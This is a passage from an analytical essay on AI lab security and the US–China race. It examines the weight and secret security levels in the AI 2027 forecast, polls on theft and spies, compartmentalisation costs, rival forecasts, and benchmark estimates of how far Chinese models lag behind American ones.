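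The forecast's whole-number security levels are decimal scores rounded down, and the decimals are better for modelling. In April OpenBrain scores 3.8 for weights and 3.3 for secrets, so it is close to WSL 4 but not to SSL 4. In August its secrets score is 3.9, which still rounds down to 3, so the whole number doesn't show the progress since April.

Weights are more secure than methods for most of the period because they are easier to guard. RAND points out that many employees don't need to read a model's weights to use it, so a company can give them an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it. It can't do the same with a training method that engineers have to understand.

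OpenBrain's access list shrinks by 85% between December and April. This is partly due to government pressure and partly because AI is taking over the researchers' work, so most of them no longer need access. In a slower takeoff, where people still do the research, the same cut would slow OpenBrain down much more, and it might decide against it. A forecaster who delays automation by two years should therefore delay the SSL timeline too, even if their assumptions about spies and the government stay the same.

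### The polls behind it

Some of the security figures come from two small polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 27 participants answered three questions. Twenty-one (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought no company would secure its weights to SL5 without government help and either a legal requirement or strong legal incentives. Fifteen disagreed that the government could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months, even if it made this its top defence priority and budgeted more than $100 billion.

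The second poll, in January 2025, had only ten participants. They gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected the group to avoid this. For a Chinese project, they gave 32%. They gave a 47% chance that if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would find out within a month. If the US government learned that China had stolen a model with perfect scores on a hacking benchmark, they gave a 33% chance that it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months.

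Multiplying the last two answers gives about a 15% chance that the government would both notice quickly and reach SL5 within six months. Dean allows for this by assuming that getting from WSL 3 to WSL 5 takes 12 months. The forecast is more optimistic than the poll about detection. It has the government finding out within four weeks, because it would be watching more closely when AI is advancing this fast. That is reasonable for a single storyline, but someone who relied on the poll would leave out early detection in about half of their scenarios.

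With ten people, one strong opinion can move an average by several points. The participants had also chosen to attend workshops on AI security, so they may worry about theft more than most people. The 78% comes from a larger sample, but the question was not about China, or about 2027 in particular.

### Can a company with spies reach SSL 5?

The answer about spies provides a rough check on the end of Dean's timeline, which has no spies in December 2027. If a group of 200 people has a 51% chance of including at least one spy, and each person is equally and independently likely to be one, then about one person in 280 is a spy. At that rate, a group of 100 would still have a 30% chance of including at least one.

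Anyone with privileged access can by definition see more than the kilobyte that SSL 5 allows to escape. If a spy can pass on everything they see, a company needs a 95% chance of having no spies at all, and at the poll's rate it could give only about 14 people that access. Cutting the staff to 100 is therefore not enough for SSL 5, because the company would also have to make spies about seven times rarer. Dean also relies on moving researchers to secure sites, cutting off outside connections and having superhuman AI watch the staff, and in this calculation those measures have to provide most of the protection.

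A company could also compartmentalise what its employees know, which is the central principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 report. Suppose the company splits its secrets evenly among ten groups of ten people, and nobody sees another group's work. One spy could then take at most a tenth of the secrets, which SSL 5 permits. Two spies could take more, but at the poll's rate the chance of having two or more among 100 people is about 5%. The company would therefore just about reach SSL 5 without catching any spies.

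This is too simple, because secrets do not divide evenly, managers need an overview, and researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The AIs doing the research would need compartments too. The RAND team warns that internal AI tools may show employees information they have no permission to see, and by late 2027 OpenBrain has far more AI researchers than human ones.

### What the theft sets off

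The theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 affects security on both sides. In America, it leads the government to get involved, and the first priority is to prevent another theft of weights. OpenBrain closes some of its fast outside connections, which gets it to WSL 4 by May. Most of the clearances and surveillance come later, so the secrets score lags behind.

The theft is only one cause of the American effort. OpenBrain had already moved from WSL 2 to WSL 3 in 2026, because its models had begun to speed up research and its lead over China had become more valuable. In the AI Futures Project's story, the President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract shortly before the theft, too late to prevent it. A twelve-month effort that reaches WSL 5 in December 2027 also has to start about two months before the theft, which happens in February 2027.

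China's secrecy depends more directly on the theft. While DeepCent is six months behind, it has few ideas that would help OpenBrain, and Chinese companies gain more by sharing with each other than they lose by being open. Once the theft brings DeepCent close to the frontier, it has ideas worth protecting, so it isolates and watches its employees. Its secrets score goes from 1.5 in December 2026 to 4.4 in August 2027, ahead of OpenBrain's. It gets rid of its last American spy in May, three months before OpenBrain is free of Chinese spies.

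China protects its weights for a different reason. From mid-2026 its leaders fear American sabotage, so they begin building an isolated site for chips and researchers before China has stolen any weights. DeepCent scores 3.4 for weight security in December 2026, slightly higher than OpenBrain.

### Leakage with no detected theft

If China keeps learning OpenBrain's methods but never steals a model, American officials get no single alarming event. AI Futures Project describes theft of secrets as much harder to detect than theft of weights, so years of leakage might provoke less of a response than one suspicious transfer.

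Extending OpenBrain's 2026 rate of progress into later years gives a slow version of the timeline. Its weights score rose by 0.6 that year and its secrets score by 0.4. At those rates, it would reach WSL 4 in early 2028 and WSL 5 in late 2029, but SSL 3 only in mid-2028 and SSL 5 in 2033. The levels are not evenly spaced, so these dates are only a rough outer limit. The secrets score would probably rise much faster, because more capable models would give the government other reasons to act and automation would still let OpenBrain shrink its access list.

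In China, DeepCent would stay six or seven months behind and would have little reason to become secretive, so its SSL would probably remain at 1 or 2 through 2027. Its weights would still be fairly well protected, because fear of sabotage came first. However, the American cyberattacks in the story are retaliation for the theft and might not happen without it.

If the Americans discovered the leak, most likely by catching a spy, they would tighten clearances and access before restricting the datacentres' connections. SSL could then rise before WSL, which reverses the order in AI 2027.

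An undetected theft is worse for OpenBrain than either of these cases. DeepCent gets the model, comes close to the frontier and starts guarding its own secrets, while OpenBrain carries on at its earlier pace. A forecaster who models an undetected theft should keep the Chinese half of the security timeline and slow the American half.

### Figures that do not match

The forecast contains several slips, one of which affects the results. The table gives OpenBrain SSL 5 in December 2027, but in the text Dean says that level takes three to six months of further effort and arrives in 2028. The later date seems better because it leaves time for the extra measures after the staff falls to 100 and avoids a jump from SSL 3.9 to SSL 5 in four months. It also means a top-priority Chinese operation could still get OpenBrain's secrets throughout 2027, which might help explain DeepCent's surprisingly high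 multiplier that December.

The other slips do less harm:

- The ratio of two terabytes to one kilobyte is two billion, not about a million.
- An 8-terabyte model in December 2026 would require a thief to move 4 terabytes a month to finish in two months. The table has 2.5, which would take more than three months.
- China's SSL before the theft is 2 in the text but 1 in the table for December 2026.
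- The definition of privileged access uses the top 20 kilobytes in one place and the top 10 in another. Either way, such an employee can see more than one kilobyte.

The main scenario calls OpenBrain's protection in May 2027 "3-month SL4" and treats it as WSL 4. The two labels are consistent because WSL 4 requires only two months, which leaves a one-month safety margin. AI Futures Project adds that the measure does not guarantee protection against a level 5 operation.

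### What high security costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report on algorithmic insights in July 2026, more than a year after AI 2027. They drew on 20 experts and found 44 ways, in nine categories, for an attacker to obtain insights. Six of these apply only to insights, and the other 38 also apply to weights. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five levels of attacker.

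An ISL is a set of precautions, whereas an SSL is a result measured in kilobytes, so a company that adopts every measure in ISL4 does not automatically have SSL4. The RAND team deliberately does not estimate how much damage a particular theft would do, and cites Dean's forecast as an example of a more quantitative approach.

Compartmentalisation gets stricter with each level. At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

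The first two levels cost little, and an ordinary company that takes security seriously can reach ISL3. The higher levels change how people live and work. ISL4 requires staff to report personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, take mandatory holidays and work only from approved locations. ISL5 bans all remote work on the protected insights and adds government-style clearances, separate suppliers for different compartments and living quarters on site. Constructing the secure buildings alone can take years.

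The experts broadly agreed that these measures are expensive and that strong protection needs them, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights is worth the expense. Most of those with an intelligence background considered advanced physical protection essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to reduce productivity more when it protects insights than when it protects weights, because it restricts conversations and documents instead of a file on a server. They also treat insight security as an addition to weight security, since a thief can recover some methods from stolen weights. A company may still choose a lower level of security for its insights, such as ISL2 alongside SL4 for its weights, if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

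A forecast that assumes high security for secrets should therefore also account for slower research. In the earlier example with a leader at 1, a follower at 0.5 and a leak rate of 1, the steady gap is half a year. If security halves the leak rate but also slows the leader by 10%, the steady gap grows to 0.8 years. If it slows the leader by 25%, the steady gap is still half a year, so the leader progresses more slowly without gaining a larger lead.

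Strong security also takes time to build. In 2024 RAND thought that companies could take most of the urgent steps within about a year, but that defences against the most capable states might take five years. A co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, an industry group of about 40 people, said in the talk *Security* (2025) that it wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years, which means by May 2028. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is only a first version. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published that August, provides a design for running trained models, but not for developing new ones. Reaching WSL 5 by December 2027 would therefore take a crash programme, which is what AI 2027 describes.

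### Deciding what to protect first

A forecaster can estimate when work on a defence would need to start by counting back from the date when a loss would begin to matter by the time the defence takes to build. For weights, that date is when the leader first has a model that would greatly speed up a thief's research. In AI 2027, that is January 2027, when OpenBrain has Agent-2.

The deadline for protecting secrets depends on how fast research is accelerating. If research proceeds at a constant pace, a leader has to start early, because the gap widens slowly after the leak shrinks. In the example above, halving the leak rate has only 40% of its eventual effect in the first year. In a takeoff, most of the research comes late, so a late start can still protect most of it. Under the published multipliers, about four fifths of the research OpenBrain does between December 2026 and August 2027 comes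 after April, so April 2027 is a reasonable deadline.

| Assumption | Protect first | Deadline in AI 2027 | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft, soon detected | Weights | January 2027 | January 2026 for WSL 5, October 2026 for WSL 4 |
| Repeated or undetected theft | Weights, with better detection | January 2027, then before each new model | The same, with detection earlier |
| Leakage only | Secrets | April 2027 | December 2026 for SSL 3, years earlier for ISL5 |

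The start dates are based on Dean's figure of 12 months for WSL 5, the three months OpenBrain needs to reach WSL 4 after the theft, and the four months it takes to go from SSL 2 to SSL 3. If WSL 5 instead took five years, RAND's figure for the strongest defences, work on it would have had to start in early 2022.

If the weights cannot be secured in time, keeping methods secret becomes more urgent, even for a forecaster who expects a theft. Agent-2 is much less useful to DeepCent if DeepCent's own methods are six months out of date when it steals the model, so stopping leaks before the theft greatly reduces what DeepCent gains from it.

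*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. On AI 2027's calendar, a company still at that level in December 2026 is too late to reach WSL 5 by January, and probably too late to reach WSL 4. It could still close its fast connections over the following months, which has little downside under any of these assumptions, and shorten its access list by April.

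## How other forecasts treat the same choice

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to protect its weights by January 2027 and its algorithmic secrets by about April. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the opposite order in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays about the approach of AGI, which says that algorithmic secrets need the highest level of security years before weights do. Later forecasts disagree with both on which route the follower uses, whether it ever catches up, how much compute matters and what the leader should protect.

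### Secrets years before weights

Aschenbrenner argues that methods become valuable to steal before model weights do. Stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to build it would have done little for China, and a stolen model becomes a disaster only once models can do AI research. He thought American companies were already finding the methods that lead to such a model in 2024. The companies were running short of training text and were trying to get past this "data wall" with reinforcement learning and AI-generated data. He expected those methods to leak within 12 to 24 months, after which better security could not undo the leak. If they stayed secret, he thought China would be unable to get past the data wall, even with far more compute.

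*Situational Awareness* estimates that keeping the secrets is worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. The estimate is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four. The estimate therefore relies on Aschenbrenner's expectation that American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. If China's methods would be only six months behind even then, the secrets are worth a little under twice the compute.

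Aschenbrenner thought protection for methods and for weights had to be ready at different times, but he wanted work on both to start at once, because secure datacentres need new hardware and years of practice. He most fears that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and start an explosion of its own. That would erase any American lead, even if China had been far behind. AI 2027 describes a milder version, in which China steals Agent-2 but a shortage of chips still holds DeepCent back. Aschenbrenner doesn't rely on a chip shortage to hold China back, and thinks China may be able to build giant datacentres more easily than the US can.

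Early secrets probably don't stay so valuable. Under AI 2027's multipliers, OpenBrain does roughly three years of human research between mid-2024 and the end of 2026, then about five more in the next eight months. A follower that learned everything from the earlier period would still lack most of that research. Aschenbrenner could reply that the later work builds on the earlier breakthroughs, so a project without them would remain stuck at the data wall. This holds only if the follower cannot find the breakthroughs itself or infer them from products. DeepSeek released R1, which relied on reinforcement learning, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. This kind of wall may therefore delay a capable follower by months rather than years.

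Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that security slows research. He argues that America is better off with 90% of its speed as a national advantage than with full speed and rivals instantly stealing everything. That is true if the choice is between perfect security and none. But in the earlier example, halving the leak rate widened the lead when it slowed the leader by 10%, and did not widen it when it slowed the leader by 25%.

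*Situational Awareness* is fairly optimistic that companies can keep secrets. It argues that only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough, and that trading firms survive even though an employee could give away their advantage in an hour's conversation. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has cut its access list to 200 people by August 2027, but one of them is a spy.

### Weights first and secrets soon after

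In an online discussion of plans for short timelines, one participant proposed an order of protections closer to AI 2027's. Under this proposal, a company should be able to protect its weights against a top-priority state attack by the time AI makes research ten times faster. Soon afterwards, it should have the same level of protection for its secrets and against unauthorised use of its models inside its own datacentres.

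Unauthorised use would let a foreign state run the leader's model on the leader's chips, so its own shortage of compute would not matter. Neither theft nor leakage provides this advantage. The state could presumably run the model this way only on a small scale before someone noticed.

The participant pointed out that "ten times faster" could refer to research progress or to the labour that goes into it. OpenBrain's progress is ten times faster in June 2027, six months before Dean has the company reach WSL 5. If only the labour were ten times faster, AI 2027's estimates imply that progress would be nearly four times faster, a speed OpenBrain reaches in March. The participant still wanted full protection in that case, but thought it might be less important because chips would limit what a thief could do.

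The proposed standard is an 80–90% chance of holding out against a top-priority Chinese effort for two years. This is stricter than Dean's WSL 5, which requires a 95% chance of stopping an attacker who has less than two months. A company at that level would have only a 54% chance of keeping its weights through two years of independent two-month attempts. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, thought nobody could protect a file in regular use even to the 80% standard. He or she preferred to plan for what happens after a theft. A forecaster who agrees should include at least one theft by default.

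### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and another in which Chinese models are only a few months behind. The US gets the longer lead by stopping chip smuggling, closing off Chinese companies' access to foreign datacentres, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and disrupting distillation. The race is close if the US leaves these loopholes open or relaxes its controls.

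The long lead is a bolder forecast than the close race, which looks a lot like the present. Anthropic says American models are now "at least several months" ahead, so China could reach the close race by keeping pace. The paper's introduction describes China "even overtaking America", but the close-race scenario doesn't go that far.

Anthropic puts most weight on compute. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study in which tighter chip controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic argues that a lead in chips becomes a lead in algorithms, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. *Why America Wins* makes a similar case. Anthropic puts the next most weight on distillation, which it treats, along with using American models to help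 with research, as the main way for Chinese companies to get more from the chips they have. Tighter chip controls would also weaken distillation, since training on a rival's answers takes compute.

Anthropic does not list theft of weights as a way for China to catch up. This is a large omission in a forecast of a long lead, because one stolen copy of an up-to-date model could remove much of a 12-month lead at once. The company had restricted access to Mythos Preview only a month earlier, which gave China a reason to steal it.

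The simple gap model gives some idea of what that lead would require. The AI Futures Project's guesses implied a follower six months behind, with its own research at a fifth of the leader's pace and a leak rate of 1.6. If distillation were half of that leak and the US stopped it completely, the follower would be about 11 months behind after two years. If tighter chip controls also halved the pace of the follower's own research, the lag would be 12 months. To reach 24 months, the US would have to stop more than nine tenths of all leakage, including leaks through publications, staff moves and spies.

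This calculation keeps the leader's pace constant, but Anthropic expects progress to accelerate. As in the earlier examples, acceleration makes a long lag harder to maintain. Using AI 2027's figures, a project 12 months behind in December 2027 would have a multiplier of 2, compared with OpenBrain's 1,000. Anthropic may be right that the capability gap would grow, but saying that the lead would also grow in months is a much stronger claim.

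Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it proposes. It sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would gain from limits on Chinese companies, a law against distillation and government promotion of American AI abroad. None of its three recommendations would require AI companies to adopt expensive security for their weights or methods. The forecast could still be correct, but the routes it lists match the actions the company wants the government to take.

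### A model without a follower

The AI Futures Project's later takeoff model, released in December 2025, includes only one AI project. It predicts how fast a leading company would automate its coding and then its research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and how fast its AIs would improve after that. When the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in August 2026, it added a simulation of the leader's training runs and new ways to estimate when AI will take over coding. It did not add a second project, so the model cannot predict the gap between the leader and a follower. Forecasters can use its output for the leader's pace, but they have to add their own assumptions about a follower, theft and leaks.

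The model still affects how much those assumptions matter. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years. With a leak rate of 1.6, a theft at the start of that period would keep 20% of its value after one year and less than 1% after three, ignoring any lasting boost to the follower's research. The theft in AI 2027 matters partly because the events after it happen so quickly.

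The fastest takeoffs in the model come mainly from improvements in the AIs' research taste. A trained model carries that skill in its weights, so a thief gets it immediately, while a follower that only learns the methods has to train its own model to have it. Calculating from coding ability alone would therefore undervalue a theft late in a takeoff.

### Publishing the methods

The AI Futures Project presents its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock up algorithmic secrets, but *Plan A* recommends publishing nearly all of them while keeping weights and some training data secret. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo contrasted this openness with AI projects hoarding their secrets for competitive reasons.

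The team considers it incredibly difficult to keep methods from a determined state. It guesses, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects if nearly all research were public, 47% if researchers worked at a secure site but could go home, and 14% even if they had to stay there. Publication reduces the incentive to race, since a company gains little from a new method that its competitors can read about immediately. Plan A restricts the discovery of new methods so that secret projects have less to learn.

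Another bandwidth limit partly protects the weights. Research datacentres can send out about one megabyte per second, and anyone can inspect what leaves. At that rate, a file the size of Agent-3 would take nearly four months to transfer.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, by Thomas Larsen, lists the plan's open questions, including how to limit the gains from distillation and whether governments could tell early on if they can prevent weight theft. In the scenario, governments are confident enough to resume development in January 2030, but Larsen says they could stay paused if they were not.

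According to a reply under Larsen's post, Plan A can tolerate leaks because algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not. The plan therefore lets the world's supply of chips grow while holding back algorithmic progress. Larsen's best guess is that a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. In the original takeoff forecast, a project with a tenth of the chips worked only 2.5 times slower.

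The newer estimate also helps explain DeepCent's position in AI 2027. It implies that a project with half the leader's chips works at about 58% of the leader's pace, slightly below the earlier range of 61% to 76%. If DeepCent catches up by stealing Agent-2 in February 2027 and learns nothing more, it has a multiplier of 9 in August and is 2.5 months behind. Dean's published figures imply a multiplier of 10 and a gap of 2.3 months. A chip shortage and one theft then account for nearly all of the August gap, provided DeepCent already has OpenBrain's methods when it steals the model.

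Some readers think Plan A is too relaxed about leaks. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argues for restricting the spread of research, because breakthroughs such as the transformer spread when their inventors published them. A published algorithm that could run on modest hardware would make control of large datacentres useless. Another commenter thinks such an algorithm is unlikely, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a secret project could read about most new methods but would gain little from them.

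Others doubt that China would want the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, and its author is unsure whether the lead will grow or whether China would see it as a threat. A co-author of the plan conceded that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but added that America would then have more. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a shared danger does not determine who keeps the lead or who gets access to frontier research. Publishing the methods gives China much of that access, so Americans who value their lead may see openness as a concession.

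### Slowing down alone

The AI Futures Project recommends less openness if the US slows down without China. Under its August 2026 proposals, companies would spend 5% of their compute on safety research at first, and perhaps 25% later. They would publish this research, except for details such as a model's architecture. The team says publishing everything seems less attractive without a deal, though this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

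The team also sees slowing down as a way to protect the American lead. American companies cannot yet keep out state attackers, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Going slower while improving security could leave a larger lead when it matters most, and in the meantime China would have only weaker American models to steal or distill.

The gap model suggests that a halt to prevent theft helps preserve the US lead only if theft is quite likely. With the same assumptions as before, a six-month halt reduces a six-month lead to about two months. If a theft would otherwise erase the lead, and the halt gives companies time to prevent it, the US comes out ahead on average only if the theft was at least about 70% likely. The team's case for slowing down doesn't depend on this, since its main aim is to reduce the risk that AI takes over.

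Another proposal would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then have better models than the companies' own researchers. The team estimates that China is four to eight months behind. If China ignored the rule, its researchers could initially use models one to five months ahead of those helping American researchers, and they could also use the newer American models on sale. The team responds that the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

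### The forecasts side by side

The table compares AI 2027 with the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Follower's route | Does it catch up? | Role of compute | Security measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One theft of weights, plus leaked methods | Briefly, in the slowdown ending | Keeps China behind | Weights first, then methods |
| *Situational Awareness* | Leaked methods, then perhaps stolen weights | Yes, if it steals an automated researcher | Matters less than secrets, and China may build more | Methods now, weights before AGI |
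| Anthropic, long lead | Distillation and evasion of chip controls, both mostly blocked | No, it is 12–24 months behind | Decisive | Chip controls and action against distillation |
| Anthropic, close race | The same routes, left open | Nearly, it is a few months behind | China evades its shortage | Too little of either |
| AI Futures Project, takeoff model | None | No follower in the model | Limits the leader's research | None |
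| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Published methods | Yes, by design | Main limit on secret projects | Secret weights, public methods |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 proposals | Distillation and American methods | In about a year if the US halts | A way to slow American companies | Better security while progress is slower |

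## How to check the assumptions against 2025 and 2026

Each assumption implies a different pattern in the follower's lag. If the follower steals one model, its lag should fall suddenly and then grow. It should grow by half a month every month if the follower works at half the leader's pace and learns nothing more from the leader. If methods keep leaking at a constant rate, the lag should stay roughly steady, or shrink while the leader accelerates. If the lag depends mainly on chips, it should grow some time after the follower's share of the world's compute falls, and shrink some time after that share rises.

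Until DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February 2027, the only relevant factors in AI 2027 are leakage of methods and a chip shortage. Events up to December 2026 therefore can't test the theft, but they can test the six-month lag that the scenario gives for mid-2026 and the lag of about eight months that Dean's multipliers imply for the end of that year.

### Lags on general benchmarks

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American. Up to December 2025 the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

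Chinese scores rise in jumps. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145, slightly above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from late March, so China was about four months behind. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all released flagship models over the following months, but none scored noticeably higher. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December, China was about eight months behind. Companies that release a few models a year will produce this pattern without stealing anything, so a sudden fall in the lag does not by itself show a theft.

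The scores are also too imprecise to distinguish a five-month lag from a seven-month one using a single model. The Qwen3 model's score has a margin of error of about three points either way. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so three points correspond to between two and three months of progress.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have lagged state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, although some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

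The average gap was eight points, which would be seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures are consistent if the leading models have recently improved by about 24 points a year. Edwards and Emberson compare the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. As in the earlier example of an accelerating leader, the follower appears close in months but remains far behind in capability.

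The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag for a single model. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. Its statistical method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students and the benchmark tasks were exam questions.

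On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked about two months behind. The difference comes mainly from tests that DeepSeek left out, some of which are not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of translating software into other programming languages, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked them based on how DeepSeek scored. The choice of tests moved the estimate by six months, which is as long as the lag that AI 2027 predicts.

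### Lags on hacking tasks

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a narrower set of skills, those used in cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models' lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

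The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. In one of them, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best American model even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore longer than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

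AISI also warns that its results don't show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched only models released before those two.

### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, prompting claims that the American lead in AI had disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building what users see on a web page. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months.

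Kimi K3's results vary greatly by subject. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in the front-end ranking, which is based on people's preferences between web pages. It also reports that K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%.

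Kimi K3 also trailed the best American models at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months.

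In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated how far Kimi K3 lagged on two general indexes. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up more than half of the weight, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of the ECI. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the first index and never on the second.

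The ECI seems the better guide to catching up because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi notes that Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. A forecaster therefore doesn't need a theft or any other sudden event to explain the score.

| Source | Models | Time of release or measurement | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
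| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, network attacks | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Just under 7 |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
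| scaling01, Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Some widely quoted figures for the gap between US and Chinese models are percentages, which don't convert into months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. Whether 3% is a small gap depends on the scale. Kimi K3 scored about 3% higher than Fable 5 in the front-end ranking, and The Decoder called that a wide margin.

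The latest estimate, however, suggests that the lag has grown. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and connected this with export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be close to the eight that Dean's multipliers imply for December. But the earlier estimates differ so much that one more cannot establish that the lag has grown.

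### Documented thefts and leaks

No public source appears to confirm that any state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* that Google's security researchers reported a rise in distillation but had observed no direct attacks on frontier models.

This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. The security professionals in Dean's poll gave less than even odds that the US government would find out about a theft within a month, and a company or government that did find out might keep it quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology. The company told its staff, but the public didn't learn of it until 2024.

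Weights have leaked in less dramatic ways. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked one of the French company's models. Neither was a frontier model, and in both cases the developer had already given the file to outsiders, so limits on uploads from its own datacentres would not have prevented the leak. A company that keeps its best model inside its own datacentres avoids this risk.

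In the best-known prosecution, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with companies in China, Ding had copied files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI supercomputers, but not model weights or training methods. In the gap equation, such files would mostly help a follower get more out of its compute. Ding began copying them in 2022, almost four years before the verdict, so any comparable leak from 2026 may not come to light until well after the period that AI 2027 describes.

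Companies also leak methods by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a routine update. The code gave competitors useful insights into how Anthropic had built the software around its model, but it contained no weights.

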